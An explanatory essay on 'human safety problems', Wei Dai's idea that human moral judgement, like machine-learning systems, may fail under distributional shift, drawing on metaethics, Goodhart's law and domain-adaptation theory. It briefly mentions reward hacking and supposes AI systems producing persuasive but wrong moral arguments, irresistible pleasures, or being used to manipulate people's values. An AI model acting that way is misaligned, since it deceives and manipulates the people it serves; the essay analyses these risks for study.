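# Human safety problems: how human moral judgement can fail in unfamiliar situations, with or without AI

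## The claim that humans are not safe in unfamiliar situations

A human safety problem is a failure in people that corresponds to a known failure of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The phrase comes from AI safety, the field that studies how such systems go wrong and how to prevent it. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing contributor to the forum LessWrong, brought the phrase into use in December 2018. Discussion of the idea has centred on moral judgement. People's sense of right and wrong formed on a fairly narrow range of situations and may work badly in very different ones. People could therefore make grave moral mistakes while meaning well. The vocabulary for this idea comes from machine learning, where it is easiest to understand.

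### From cows on a beach to sugar

Programmers give a machine-learning system examples instead of writing out rules for it, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its answers on those examples are mostly right. The kinds of example it receives, and how often each kind appears, make up its *training distribution*. A *distributional shift* is a difference between the kinds of situation the system meets and the kinds it learned from.

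*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that image-recognition systems correctly identified cows on an Alpine pasture but classified them poorly, or did not detect them at all, when the cows stood on a beach or among waves. Algorithms trained on photographs of wild animals from a handful of locations likewise did excellently at those locations and generalised poorly to new ones. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) illustrates the cause with a model that learns to tell camels from cows on pictures in which every camel stands on sand and every cow on grass. Such a model can score well by relying on the ground, and nothing in its training penalises this until a cow appears on sand. *WildIng* (2026), a paper on recognising wildlife in photographs, still treats a move from one region of the world to another as a challenge that needs its own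 experiment.

A system with a nearly perfect record can still perform badly when conditions change. If p(x) is how often a situation x occurs in training and q(x) is how often it occurs in use, one can estimate the system's error in use by weighting its performance on each training example by q(x)/p(x), so that situations that have become more common count for more. But where p(x) is close to zero, the weights can become so large that the estimate is worthless, and where p(x) is zero, there is no example to weight. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given x has not changed, which nobody can check without knowing the right answers in the new conditions. The system may give wrong answers with high confidence, so that nobody thinks to question them.

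An *adversarial example* is a different kind of failure, in which someone alters an input on purpose so that the system gets it wrong. AIhub's *unsolved ml safety problems* (2021) explains that small, carefully crafted changes to an image are enough to make a neural network commit a mistake with high confidence. The altered picture may look ordinary to a person, and it is dangerous because someone searched for a change that would cause the mistake.

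The human craving for sugar can fail in both ways. It was useful when sugar was scarce, because sweet foods were a good source of energy and nobody could get enough of them to be harmed. Now that sugar is cheap, the same craving damages people's health, which is an example of distributional shift. The counterpart of an adversarial example would be a recipe that a manufacturer finds by testing many and keeping the one people find hardest to stop eating. The manufacturer could do this without understanding the craving or wishing anyone ill.

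A cow on a beach looks unusual, and a careful observer might take that as a warning. The change in the sugar case is harder to notice, because sugar tastes the same as it always has and only the amount available is different. Human judgement can therefore fail both in situations that are plainly new and in those that have changed but still feel ordinary.

Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, a short wiki entry on the term, makes similar pairings. It pairs distributional shift with evolutionary mismatch, in which traits that evolved in one environment fit poorly in the current one. It also pairs reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, with drug addiction. The entry labels its table speculative, and such pairings only suggest where to look for problems. The fact that people overeat sugar, for example, does not show that they misjudge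 right and wrong.

### Dai's two posts of December 2018

Dai extended the claim from appetite to values. *Human-AI Safety*, an index page on LessWrong, lists his two posts, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* (13 December 2018) and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (16 December 2018).

The first post addressed people who design AI systems. Many AI safety problems, Dai wrote, are likely to have counterparts in humans, and so designers should not begin by assuming that humans are safe. He had a particular style of reasoning in mind, one that resembles a mathematical proof by induction. It starts from a group of humans, takes their safety as given, and then tries to show that each more powerful AI system remains safe when humans train it and it joins their team. If the humans at the start are not safe, every later step inherits the defect. Dai also saw an opportunity in AI. Designers might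 build systems that are free of the human defects, or systems that support what he called humans' built-in safety mechanisms, such as moral and philosophical reflection. (The post went on to propose handing ultimate control to idealised humans in a protected environment.)

In the second post, he described how this failure might occur even if AI systems are "aligned", meaning roughly that they try to do what their users want. Such systems could still give users new powers, or put them in unprecedented circumstances, faster than the users could mature morally. The users' values would then no longer apply, or would give effectively random answers. The systems could also offer pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, or produce moral arguments that are persuasive but wrong. Dai observed that an honest attempt to find out what people most want might in effect be an unintended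 search for adversarial examples to their values. He also raised the problem of deliberate manipulation, in which some people use AI to shift others' values for their own benefit. This is also a serious worry, but it requires bad intentions, unlike the more surprising part of Dai's case.

Dai explained what he meant by "not safe" most clearly in an exchange that began shortly before the posts. He had raised the problem in a comment on a research agenda from the AI company DeepMind. A DeepMind researcher answered that it was obviously important but lay outside the agenda, which dealt with aligning one AI agent to one user. Dai replied that the division did not work. He imagined a user whose values give reasonable answers over a narrow range of situations and, outside that range, a mixture of "I don't know" and random extrapolation. An assistant that tries to get this user the highest-valued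 outcome may well end up outside the range, in a situation whose extrapolated value happens to be high. By a naive definition, the assistant has served its user perfectly. Dai thought that many people would find this unacceptable, and it is hard to disagree, since that value comes from random extrapolation rather than from anything the user prefers.

He found the parallel so obvious that he asked publicly why he seemed to be the first to point it out, or at least to publicise it. He described humans as consisting, at least in part, of modules that resemble machine-learning systems. Since evolution "designed" them with little foresight, he asked why they would lack the corresponding faults. To explain the silence, he asked whether researchers were too absorbed in narrow technical problems, worried about public relations, or too optimistic to welcome evidence that their problem was harder than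 they thought. He also asked whether badly designed institutions steered them away from the topic.

Dai received more mundane answers. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, said that papers on this topic felt harder to publish, and that researchers who hope to improve safety step by step can leave the problem until later. Shah also took silence as a weak sign of agreement, and had been applying distributional shift to human values in conversation for some months. Another commenter had seen many discussions of related questions, but few that framed them as machine-learning problems in humans. Dai's claim to have been first therefore holds for the framing, but is weaker for the underlying concern.

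Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses related philosophical arguments that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that discredits them. It reports that the literature on alignment had not discussed such arguments, which supports Dai's complaint about neglect. A debunking argument challenges a value because of where it came from, so if it succeeds, the value is suspect even in everyday life. Dai's argument is different because it can grant that everyday moral judgement is sound.

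### A weak claim and a strong one

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, asked Dai what the analogy with machine learning adds. He said everyone more or less accepts that humans behave badly on some inputs, judged by the standard of the idealised selves they would endorse. He had not stressed the parallel in his own work because the details of the problem and the available remedies seemed to him quite different from those for security flaws in machine-learning systems.

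Dai answered that he used to think humans probably had the equivalent of software bugs, meaning bad behaviour in rare edge cases. The analogy had persuaded him that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, surrounded by a lot of bad behaviour. In another remark, preserved on Issawiki, he compares a human to a badly designed AI whose safety consists only in "having passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

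The first of these views is the weak claim and the second is the strong claim. If failures are rare exceptions, people can go on trusting their judgement by default and take extra care with the odd cases. But if sensible judgement is the exception, they need a reason to trust it each time a decision falls outside the familiar range, meaning the situations in which a person's or a culture's moral judgement formed and proved reliable. Dai concluded from the analogy that people should distrust human safety much more and expect the problem to be harder to solve.

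Christiano agreed that humans might have critical failures of judgement outside some space of "comprehensible" situations, and added that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating values. He described the remaining disagreement as a mild quantitative one about which problems most deserved work. His agreement falls short of endorsing the strong claim, because one can accept that judgement fails beyond some boundary and still think that the boundary is a long way off.

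The machine-learning evidence only partly supports the strong claim. Adversarial examples lie very close to ordinary inputs, but someone has to search for them, and a random change of the same size usually does no harm. They show that failures exist near familiar inputs, but not how often someone would meet them by chance. Distributional shift is better support, because a classifier can fail to recognise a cow on a beach without an adversary choosing the image. Even so, the size of the safe region differs from system to system, and results about image classifiers do not establish how large it is for human moral judgement.

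Shah raised a related objection. He thought the analogy was weaker than it looks because humans also reason explicitly, and explicit reasoning has worked well in environments far from the one in which humans evolved. But he expected quick, intuitive value judgements to produce horrible errors anywhere outside current environments. He and Dai therefore nearly agreed about intuitions, and their dispute was about how far reasoning can correct them. Dai has since asked for research that would give empirical evidence of how serious the problem is, which suggests that the 2018 exchange left the strong claim unsettled.

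### The argument in five premises

Neither post sets out the whole argument step by step. Its parts fit together as follows:

1. Human moral judgement forms on a narrow range of situations.
2. Outside that range it is unreliable.
3. Technology moves important decisions outside that range.
4. Correction, whether through reflection or through experience, is too slow or too unreliable to catch the resulting mistakes in time.
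5. People cannot undo some of those mistakes.

The conclusion is that people may choose badly by their own true values, and may permanently lose much of the future's potential. The premises require neither malice nor a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its users do not want. Dai noted that new addictions, and new technologies in general, would arrive even without AI, but he expected AI to make matters worse by bringing them faster than people learn to handle them safely. Richard Ngo later included a version of the argument in a survey of reasons to work on AI safety.

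The strong claim is a version of premise 2 and the main support for premise 3. If people judge badly all around the familiar range, almost any large move away from it is dangerous. If only the weak claim is true, technology would seldom produce a bad case by accident, so the argument would need something more. This could be a process that searches for bad cases, as in the sweet manufacturer example, or a single decision so large and permanent that one error would do serious harm.

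Premises 4 and 5 should be considered together, because what matters is whether people recognise a mistake before it becomes permanent. A society that takes a century to recognise a mistake loses little permanently if the mistake stays reversible for two centuries, but a great deal if it becomes irreversible after ten years. A critic can therefore accept premises 1 to 3 and still reject the conclusion, by arguing that people usually find their errors in time to repair them.

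The argument also depends on all five premises being true. Suppose, for illustration, that each is 80% likely given the ones before it. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That is well short of proof, but a one-in-three chance of losing much of the future would still be reason for concern. The premises can also be partly true, and judgement that is somewhat unreliable and somewhat slow to be corrected could still cause a smaller loss.

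Premise 2 has a further difficulty, because calling a moral judgement unreliable assumes that there is something for it to be wrong about. The examples from machines and appetites hide this assumption, since the animal on the beach is a cow whatever the classifier outputs, and a doctor can measure what sugar does to the body without asking what anyone craves.

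## What it means for values to be mistaken

A reader of Dai's second post objected by asking how, if someone's values rank one outcome above another, that ranking could be wrong about what the person values. The reader accepted that values might fail to match an objective morality, but thought AI designers should then aim at that morality instead. The reader also accepted that values can conflict and change, but considered these separate issues.

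Let J(x) be a person's judgement about a situation x, and let S(x) be the correct judgement by whatever standard applies. The judgement is mistaken when J(x) ≠ S(x). For an image classifier, S(x) is what the image really contains. The reader's objection was in effect that for values S is the same as J, so no judgement could be mistaken.

Dai admitted that he had no formal answer. He relied on his view that values make sense only in a small range of situations, and thought it wrong to treat their random output elsewhere as the person's real values. The reader still objected, arguing that every basic value is arbitrary, because a value supported by a further reason is only a means to something more basic. The reader added that someone facing two utterly alien situations would probably be indifferent between them rather than rank them at random, and that even a random ranking could not be wrong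 according to the value system that produced it.

Dai answered that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood about familiar situations seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain, and he thought random extrapolation was closer to the cosmic ray. He partly accepted the point about indifference. He suggested that people's values apply to their mental models of a situation, so they may have no model to evaluate if the situation is alien enough. But he thought model-building can also go wrong, and that many ineffective charities may work like adversarial examples to the part of the mind that estimates how much good an action does. He hoped philosophy might show what could make a random ranking wrong, either by finding a right way to extend the less arbitrary parts of a person's values or by establishing whether an objective morality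 exists.

The cosmic-ray comparison is a good reason to trust some judgements less than others, but it does not show that the less trustworthy ones are mistaken. Dai can call them mistaken only if there is a right way to extend a person's values to unfamiliar situations, and the dispute is about whether there is one.

Another commenter argued that the problem is either hopeless or not real. It is hopeless if people can never identify the situations in which their values fail. If they can, their complete values already contain the correction and never really fail. But someone able to recognise a mistake may do so only after acting on it, and the human-safety argument is largely about such delays.

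### Dai's six alternatives

Dai surveyed the possible standards in an earlier post, *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. Metaethics is the study of what morality is and whether moral claims can be true. Dai found all six positions plausible and wrote the post partly because other people seemed too certain of their own views. The last column of the table below adds what a mistaken value would be under each position.

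| What is the case | Dai's label | What a mistaken value would be |
|---|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent species discover and follow them | Realist and internalist | One that conflicts with the facts |
| There are such facts, but the part of the mind that responds to them does not fully control behaviour | Realist and externalist | One that conflicts with the facts, even if the person knows it |
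| There are no such facts, but there are facts about how to turn drives, emotions and vague intuitions into preferences | Relativist | A wrong translation of one's own drives and intuitions |
| There are no facts of either kind, but each person's reflection leads to a stable result | Subjectivist | One that the person would give up on reflection |
| Reflection leads to different results depending on accidents, such as a cup of coffee beforehand | Moral anti-realist | For most people, nothing beyond a failure of rationality |
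| There are no facts even about what is rational | Normative anti-realist | At most, one that breaks a rule the person happens to accept |

In the comments on *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, one reader complained that Dai had picked six hypotheses from countless others. Another, with professional training in the subject, thought they covered much of the logical space. For the human-safety argument, the main difference between them is whether S consists of independent facts, of what people would think under better conditions, or only of the attitudes they have now.

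### Moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks

According to moral realism, some moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If that is true, the objection to Dai fails. A whole society could be wrong about how to treat animals, for example, even if nobody ever came to regret it. This standard gives the argument its strongest sense of "mistake". But realists have to explain why human judgement should ever match the moral facts, even in everyday life.

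*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues that they cannot. Street starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous, though indirect, influence on what people value. It acted on simple tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and these tendencies then influenced people's considered judgements. Nearly everyone thinks they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and ancestors with the opposite inclination would have left fewer descendants. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might feel that killing another male's offspring was sometimes called for, and human morality would look very different. Street notes that these evolutionary claims are partly speculative and that her argument depends on them being roughly right.

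Street then asks how this evolutionary history is related to the moral facts. If there is no relation, evolution affects moral judgements as wind and tides affect a boat that nobody is steering towards Bermuda. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. Moral judgements would likewise be true only by luck, so most are probably false. Reflection would not help much, because people can only test their moral judgements against their other moral judgements, which evolution has also influenced. Street compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

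Realists could say instead that natural selection favoured ancestors who were able to grasp moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. On her account, the judgement that one should repay help works like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Each links a circumstance to a response that helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce. The judgement would have helped whether or not it was true, so moral truth adds nothing to the explanation.

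Street rejects realism rather than conclude that most moral judgements are false, which she finds far-fetched. But a realist who accepts that there is no relation between evolution's influence on our values and moral truth is left with more error than the human-safety argument requires. If people's judgements are mostly false even about familiar matters, unfamiliarity is not what makes them unreliable. People would also have few sound judgements to correct the rest with, so it is hard to see what they would gain by slowing down to think.

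In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune argues that realists can explain how evolution led people to true evaluative beliefs, if pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain is usually bad. Natural selection led people to value food, health and their children's welfare by making them take pleasure in these things. If pleasure is good, these things became good too, so people's ancestors could come to value good things without perceiving a moral truth. Skarsaune calls this a "pre-established harmony". He accepts that if the assumption about pleasure and pain is false, many or most of people's evaluative beliefs are probably false too, but he thinks realists would have to say so anyway.

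Street objects to this kind of appeal to pain. To defend the claim that pain is bad, she says, realists must define pain as a sensation that the sufferer is inclined to want to stop, which makes its badness depend on an attitude after all. Skarsaune replies that realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit never denied this sort of dependence. They hold that moral facts are independent of people's beliefs and judgements, and an immediate dislike of a sensation is neither a belief nor a judgement. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, instead defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts, arguing that the three main objections to it fail.

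Skarsaune's version of realism fits the human-safety argument fairly well. He thinks evolution pushed people towards the truth in core matters such as health, happiness and social standing. In more peripheral areas it may have pushed them away from the truth, though its influence there also seems weaker. For instance, most people he knows reject the inborn tendency to treat outsiders worse. This picture of a reliable core with less reliable edges is close to premise 2. However, Skarsaune divides moral questions by subject rather than familiarity, and a new drug could raise an unfamiliar question about pleasure itself. His assumption also concerns only what is good for the person who feels the pleasure or pain. It does not settle how much one person's pleasure should matter to someone else, which many large collective decisions depend on.

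Some debunking arguments have narrower targets than Street's. Dale and Saad compare such arguments to learning that a pill caused one's belief that baobab trees are native to Australia. The discovery removes the grounds for the belief without showing that it is false. Dale and Saad list arguments of this kind against selfish values, the desire for retribution and favouring humans over other animals. People who gave up all of these would have drastically different values. Dale and Saad stress that the arguments are extremely controversial. People could also take them too far. The reasoning that removes a prejudice against outsiders might, if applied too widely, also remove a warranted concern for friends and family.

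Dale and Saad also distinguish between slight and serious errors in human values. The values might be slightly wrong because human categories only approximate the real moral distinctions, and acting on them might still have tolerable results. Or they might be wrong in ways that matter immensely. The human-safety argument requires serious errors, at least in unfamiliar situations, and a value's evolutionary origin does not show how serious its error is.

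### What a better-informed self would want

A second kind of standard does not depend on independent moral facts. The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that moral claims are about how an ideal observer would react, where an ideal observer is impartial, dispassionate and knows all the relevant facts. Peter Railton later suggested that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want their actual self to want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. He proposed that a powerful AI should aim at humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky writes about moral facts, but *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* places him closest to the relativist position, or perhaps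 the subjectivist one.

In each case S is some set of *idealised values*, meaning what people would value after learning, thinking and experiencing more under good conditions. Street, who rejects realism, uses a version of this standard to show that people can still make moral mistakes. Suppose a man thinks that belonging to an out-group is a reason to treat someone worse. He is mistaken if he would no longer think so in *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which he has tested all his judgements against one another and resolved the conflicts.

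The human-safety argument works well on this standard. People's judgements about an unfamiliar situation may differ from those they would reach after idealisation, and they may act before finding out. Everyday moral judgements can still be mostly sound, because idealisation starts from them. But debunking arguments retain some force. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong but would drop the belief on learning how it evolved, so the belief conflicts with the person's own idealised values.

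The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has held a view of this kind as his best guess, but he doubts that it can provide a single authoritative standard. In an easy case, a man wants his puppy to be happy, unaware that it is a simple robot without consciousness. He is mistaken about a fact, and better information would correct him. Most of the cases that interest philosophers involve conflicts between values, which facts alone may not resolve. If a machine had the goal of making paperclips stored in one part of its program, engineers could improve its knowledge without changing the goal. Human beliefs, desires and habits of thought are too tangled to separate this way. The idealising procedure is supposed to work out what a person's values are, so nobody can use those values to check that it has preserved them.

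One of the three ways Carlsmith considers for choosing the procedure is to give the person full information and see what they want. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines and cannot explain why in terms his present self would understand. It is unclear whether this being has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. The order in which someone learns things might also affect what they end up wanting. Carlsmith describes a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists without containing a falsehood or a logical error. An altruist might regard the book as brainwashing before reading it and as an insight afterwards, and there is no independent moral truth to settle which it is.

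Another way is to use whatever procedure for reflection the person favours now. But people can be as torn about how to reflect as about what to value. Some may favour procedures that fix their beliefs early and prevent them from learning more. That looks like a mistake, but this approach leaves no basis for criticising their preferences about reflection.

The remaining possibility is to use the idealisation procedure that the person would favour after being idealised. This is circular, since one must already know how to idealise the person to find out which procedure they would favour. It is also too easy to satisfy, because a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could look back on the brainwashing as enlightenment. Adding more checks does not help. If ten copies of Carlsmith think about a question for a thousand years, he can always ask why he should not use a hundred copies,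 or a billion years.

Several procedures might therefore be equally defensible and still give different results, although how far reflection actually converges is a separate question. Carlsmith concludes that a person's imagined selves are best seen as advisers. The person still has to choose which of them to listen to, and that choice partly creates the standard by which their values are judged.

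But he does not think that anything goes. He says none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats. This suggests a more cautious definition, in which a judgement is clearly mistaken when every defensible procedure would reject it. When the procedures disagree, there may be no single right answer. This is a problem for the human-safety argument, because the procedures seem most likely to disagree about very unfamiliar situations, where people's existing judgements give them the least to work with. The argument still applies to disasters that all of a person's plausible idealised selves would reject, but it is much weaker if every departure from one preferred idealisation is counted as a loss.

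Deferring to one's idealised self can be a mistake by one's present values. There is a lot to gain from trusting reflection if the procedures agree, but a reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that people with firm convictions also have something to lose if the procedures disagree. They could give up something worth fighting for and get a fairly arbitrary result in return.

### Present attitudes and nothing more

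The most sceptical position is that there are no moral facts and idealised values have no authority, so only a person's present attitudes count. Even then, J(x) is only one of the person's many attitudes, and it can rest on a false belief or conflict with something else they care about. The position therefore supports the reader who objected to Dai less than it seems to.

Carlsmith gives the example of a woman who would rather go to New York than San Francisco, San Francisco than Los Angeles, and Los Angeles than New York. If she pays a little each time she swaps her ticket for one she prefers, she can end up with her original ticket and less money. Another of his characters thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases do not differ in any morally relevant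 way. He has to give up at least one of these three judgements, whether or not there are moral facts.

Dai's strong claim is harder to defend on this view. If people enter a very strange situation and come to value something bizarre, but understand the facts and feel no conflict, the view implies that they are not mistaken. Their ancestors could still object in advance, because present attitudes include attitudes about the future. For example, someone alive today might think it a terrible loss for their descendants to spend their whole lives in an addictive virtual world, though the descendants may be content. On this view, neither side has any special authority.

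Later regret is an unreliable sign of a mistake. Carlsmith describes machines that produce such intense bliss that their users come to see time in them as the highest good. Those users would not regret their choice, and a mistake that killed everyone would leave nobody to regret it. Clever persuasion could also make people regret a good decision. A better test is whether the choosers would have rejected the choice beforehand if they had understood what it would lead to and noticed how it conflicted with other things they cared about. This test still idealises the choosers, but only modestly, because it does not require them to have a different character or vastly greater intelligence.

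The human-safety argument can work with this weak standard, under which a person's true values are the concerns they already have, applied consistently and with accurate beliefs. People could still permanently lose most of what they care about by making a choice they would have refused if they had understood it. But the standard gives no grounds for criticizing people whose values are cruel but consistent and do not depend on a factual error.

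The weak standard also often leaves open how to correct a mistake. The man with the suit could become consistent by giving more to distant children, or by deciding that the drowning child matters less than he thought. And judgements that are consistent across every familiar case may still not settle a new one.

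## Why familiar cases do not settle unfamiliar ones

Several rules can fit every case a person has judged and still give different answers for the next one. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander illustrated it with a child learning the word "happy". Her parents tell her that a millionaire with a loving family must be very happy and that a prisoner in chronic pain must be very sad. After enough of these remarks, she can use the word as well as anyone. But she may have learned that it means being satisfied with your life, or that it means often feeling good, because the examples fit both.

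International surveys rank countries differently depending on which of these two meanings of happiness they measure. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries come first when people report how much positive emotion they feel. If someone asks the child whether a Finn or a Costa Rican is happier, Alexander expects her to have an opinion, probably because of some random variation in how she learned the word. Someone else could hold the opposite opinion just as firmly. The two might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never discover that they mean slightly different things by the word.

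Alexander thinks the same is true of moral views. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, agrees with a religious believer that it is good to give to charity and bad to rob the poor. With unlimited power, though, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer might house everyone in giant cubes of semiprecious stone to sing God's praises. Alexander compares such views to train lines around San Francisco. The lines all follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger can take any of them. After West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

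This can also happen within one person. Alexander's moral intuitions amount to following all the lines at once, which is impossible once they separate. After that, every option seems repugnant to him because each departs from something he cares about.

### Two rules that agree until it matters

Two rules for judging outcomes can agree closely on familiar cases and still disagree on unfamiliar ones. Let x be the amount of some good thing, such as comfort, and suppose that everyone's experience so far lies between x = 0 and x = 1. One rule for how good an outcome is might be V₁(x) = x, and another might be V₂(x) = x − 0.02x³, under which very large amounts do harm.

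| x | V₁(x) | V₂(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4975 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | −10 |

At the edge of everyone's experience, the rules differ by 2%, which is probably too little for anyone to notice. People's choices between two definite amounts of comfort would not reveal the difference either if both amounts are below about x = 4.1, because both rules rank more comfort above less up to that point.

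Suppose technology lets people choose any amount of comfort up to 10. If they follow V₁ when V₂ is correct, they will choose 10 and end up worse off than with no comfort at all. If they follow V₂ when V₁ is correct, they will stop at about 4.1 and miss nearly 60% of the value they could have had. Under the human-safety argument, both outcomes are losses, although people who stopped at 4.1 might never realise what they had missed.

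More experience of familiar cases hardly helps. A thousand more judgements between 0 and 1 would still fit both rules unless they were extraordinarily precise. One sound judgement at x = 5 would be more useful, because the rules differ there by a factor of two. But x = 5 is outside the familiar range, and it is unclear whether people judge soundly there.

Choosing the simpler rule is harder to justify for values than for science. Physicists often succeed in extrapolating simple laws far beyond the conditions in which they first tested them, and they can find out by experiment when an extrapolation fails, but no experiment can measure the correct value of an outcome at x = 10. People may feel certain about such an outcome, but their certainty comes from the same judgement that is in doubt. Simplicity is also a questionable guide to values because Alexander's extreme outcomes come from applying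 one simple rule without limit.

Alexander thought this was a problem only for people who believe that morality depends on human moral concepts. He said that those who believe in independent moral facts can just do what is actually ethical. But they seem to face the problem too, because they would still have to find out which outcome is ethical, and they have the same familiar cases to learn from as everyone else.

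### How much harm an imperfect measure does

Alexander took his metaphor from Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014), which explains why the person who scores highest on one trait rarely scores highest on a related one. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, for example, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. Many other people have very strong arms, and one of them is likely to have a better combination of the other things that make for a strong grip. Even so, the person with the strongest arms will usually have a very good grip. Similarly, a small difference between two measures of goodness does not always lead to disaster, even when people pursue one of them very hard.

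Suppose 1,000 options are each scored on two measures of goodness, and the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. On average, the best option by one measure will score about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on that measure and 0.9 × 3.24, or about 2.92, on the other. The best option by the other measure would have averaged 3.24 on it, so choosing by the wrong measure lowers the expected score by about 10%. With a million options, the two figures are about 4.86 and 4.38. Searching more options therefore still improves the expected result by both measures.

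Alexander noticed that his metaphor broke down here. He wrote that, from a religious point of view, a universe full of drugged rats is completely abominable, not the second-best outcome. A loss that large usually requires the relation between the two measures to change outside the familiar range. V₁ and V₂ rise together between 0 and 1, but from about 4.1 onwards V₂ falls as V₁ rises.

These are two forms of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. Two involve someone intervening in the system or exploiting the measure, and the other two require only a search for high scores.

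In *regressional* Goodhart, a measure equals true goodness plus some random error, so choosing options with high scores also favours those whose errors happen to raise their scores. The gap between 3.24 and 2.92 is an example. Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid this effect with an inexact measure, but people can allow for it by expecting the winner to be somewhat worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat.

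In *extremal* Goodhart, the search leads to a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. This can happen because a model leaves out terms that were too small to matter in the observed cases, as when someone learns V₁ but V₂ is correct. It can also happen because the world works differently in the new region. Someone might learn exactly how wind speed varies with height near the ground and still be wrong about it above the atmospheric boundary layer. *Embedded Agency* adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply.

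The reassuring result for a correlation of 0.9 also depends on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied what happens when they are more common. In their basic model, the measure again equals true goodness plus an error, and the size of the error does not depend on how good the option is. If the errors are normally distributed, the measure loses its value very slowly as the search gets harder. But if enormous errors are more common than in a normal distribution, and also more common than enormous values of true goodness, searching harder can make the result worse, because an extremely high score is then most likely due to an extremely large error.

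El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from such cases. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than roughly the top half of the options may be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

The damage in their basic model is still limited. Better options are always more likely to pass any threshold on the measure, so the options that pass cannot be worse on average than the options as a whole. The harm can be greater if the errors depend on how good the option is, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which it grows without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption that error and goodness are independent. It finds that this makes little difference when extreme values are rare, but gives an example with more frequent extreme errors in which searching too hard is harmful.

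If Dai is right that moral judgement gets worse in strange situations, its errors probably depend on the option being judged. But nobody has measured how often very large moral errors occur. It is therefore not enough for supporters of the human-safety argument to show that human judgement is imperfect. They have to show that it gets much worse outside familiar situations, or that it is sometimes enormously wrong and people search hard enough to find the options where this happens.

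### A limit on error, and what nobody can measure

Machine-learning theory offers a more general way to state what has to go right. Someone might train a spam filter on the email of existing users and then give it to a new user who receives different kinds of message. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on how often such a filter will be wrong:

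ε_N(h) ≤ ε_F(h) + ½d(F, N) + λ

Here h is the rule the system has learned, F is the familiar range of cases and N is the new range. The term on the left, ε_N(h), is how often h gives the wrong answer in the new cases, and ε_F(h) is how often it does in the familiar ones.

The term d(F, N) measures how much the change of cases could matter to this kind of learner. Any two rules the learner might have adopted will disagree at some rate in the familiar cases and at some rate in the new ones, and d is twice the largest difference between those rates for any pair. It is large when two available rules nearly always agree in the familiar cases but often disagree in the new ones, so in effect it measures how far the familiar cases underdetermine the rule.

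The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in the familiar and new cases that any single available rule can achieve. If λ is large, no available rule works well in both sets of cases. Ben-David and colleagues point out that nobody could then expect to find a good rule for the new cases by training only on the familiar ones.

Suppose V₁ and V₂ are the only available rules for judging whether an outcome is better than nothing, and one of them is correct. Familiar cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and new cases between 0 and 10. The rules never disagree in the familiar range, but V₂ turns negative above about 7.1, so they disagree in about 29% of the new cases. Half of d is therefore 0.29. Both ε_F(V₁) and λ are zero, so someone who has learned V₁ will be wrong in at most 29% of the new cases. They will reach that limit if V₂ is correct and make no errors if V₁ is correct. A high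 limit therefore shows only that the familiar cases do not rule out serious error.

The designers of a spam filter can estimate d before anyone has labelled any of the new user's messages, because the calculation needs only the messages themselves. A related method is to train a second program to tell old messages from new ones. If it does so easily, the two collections differ in ways that the filter could detect. Estimating λ also requires correct labels for some of the new messages. Without them, the designers have to assume that λ is small, which is reasonable for spam because users broadly agree about what spam is.

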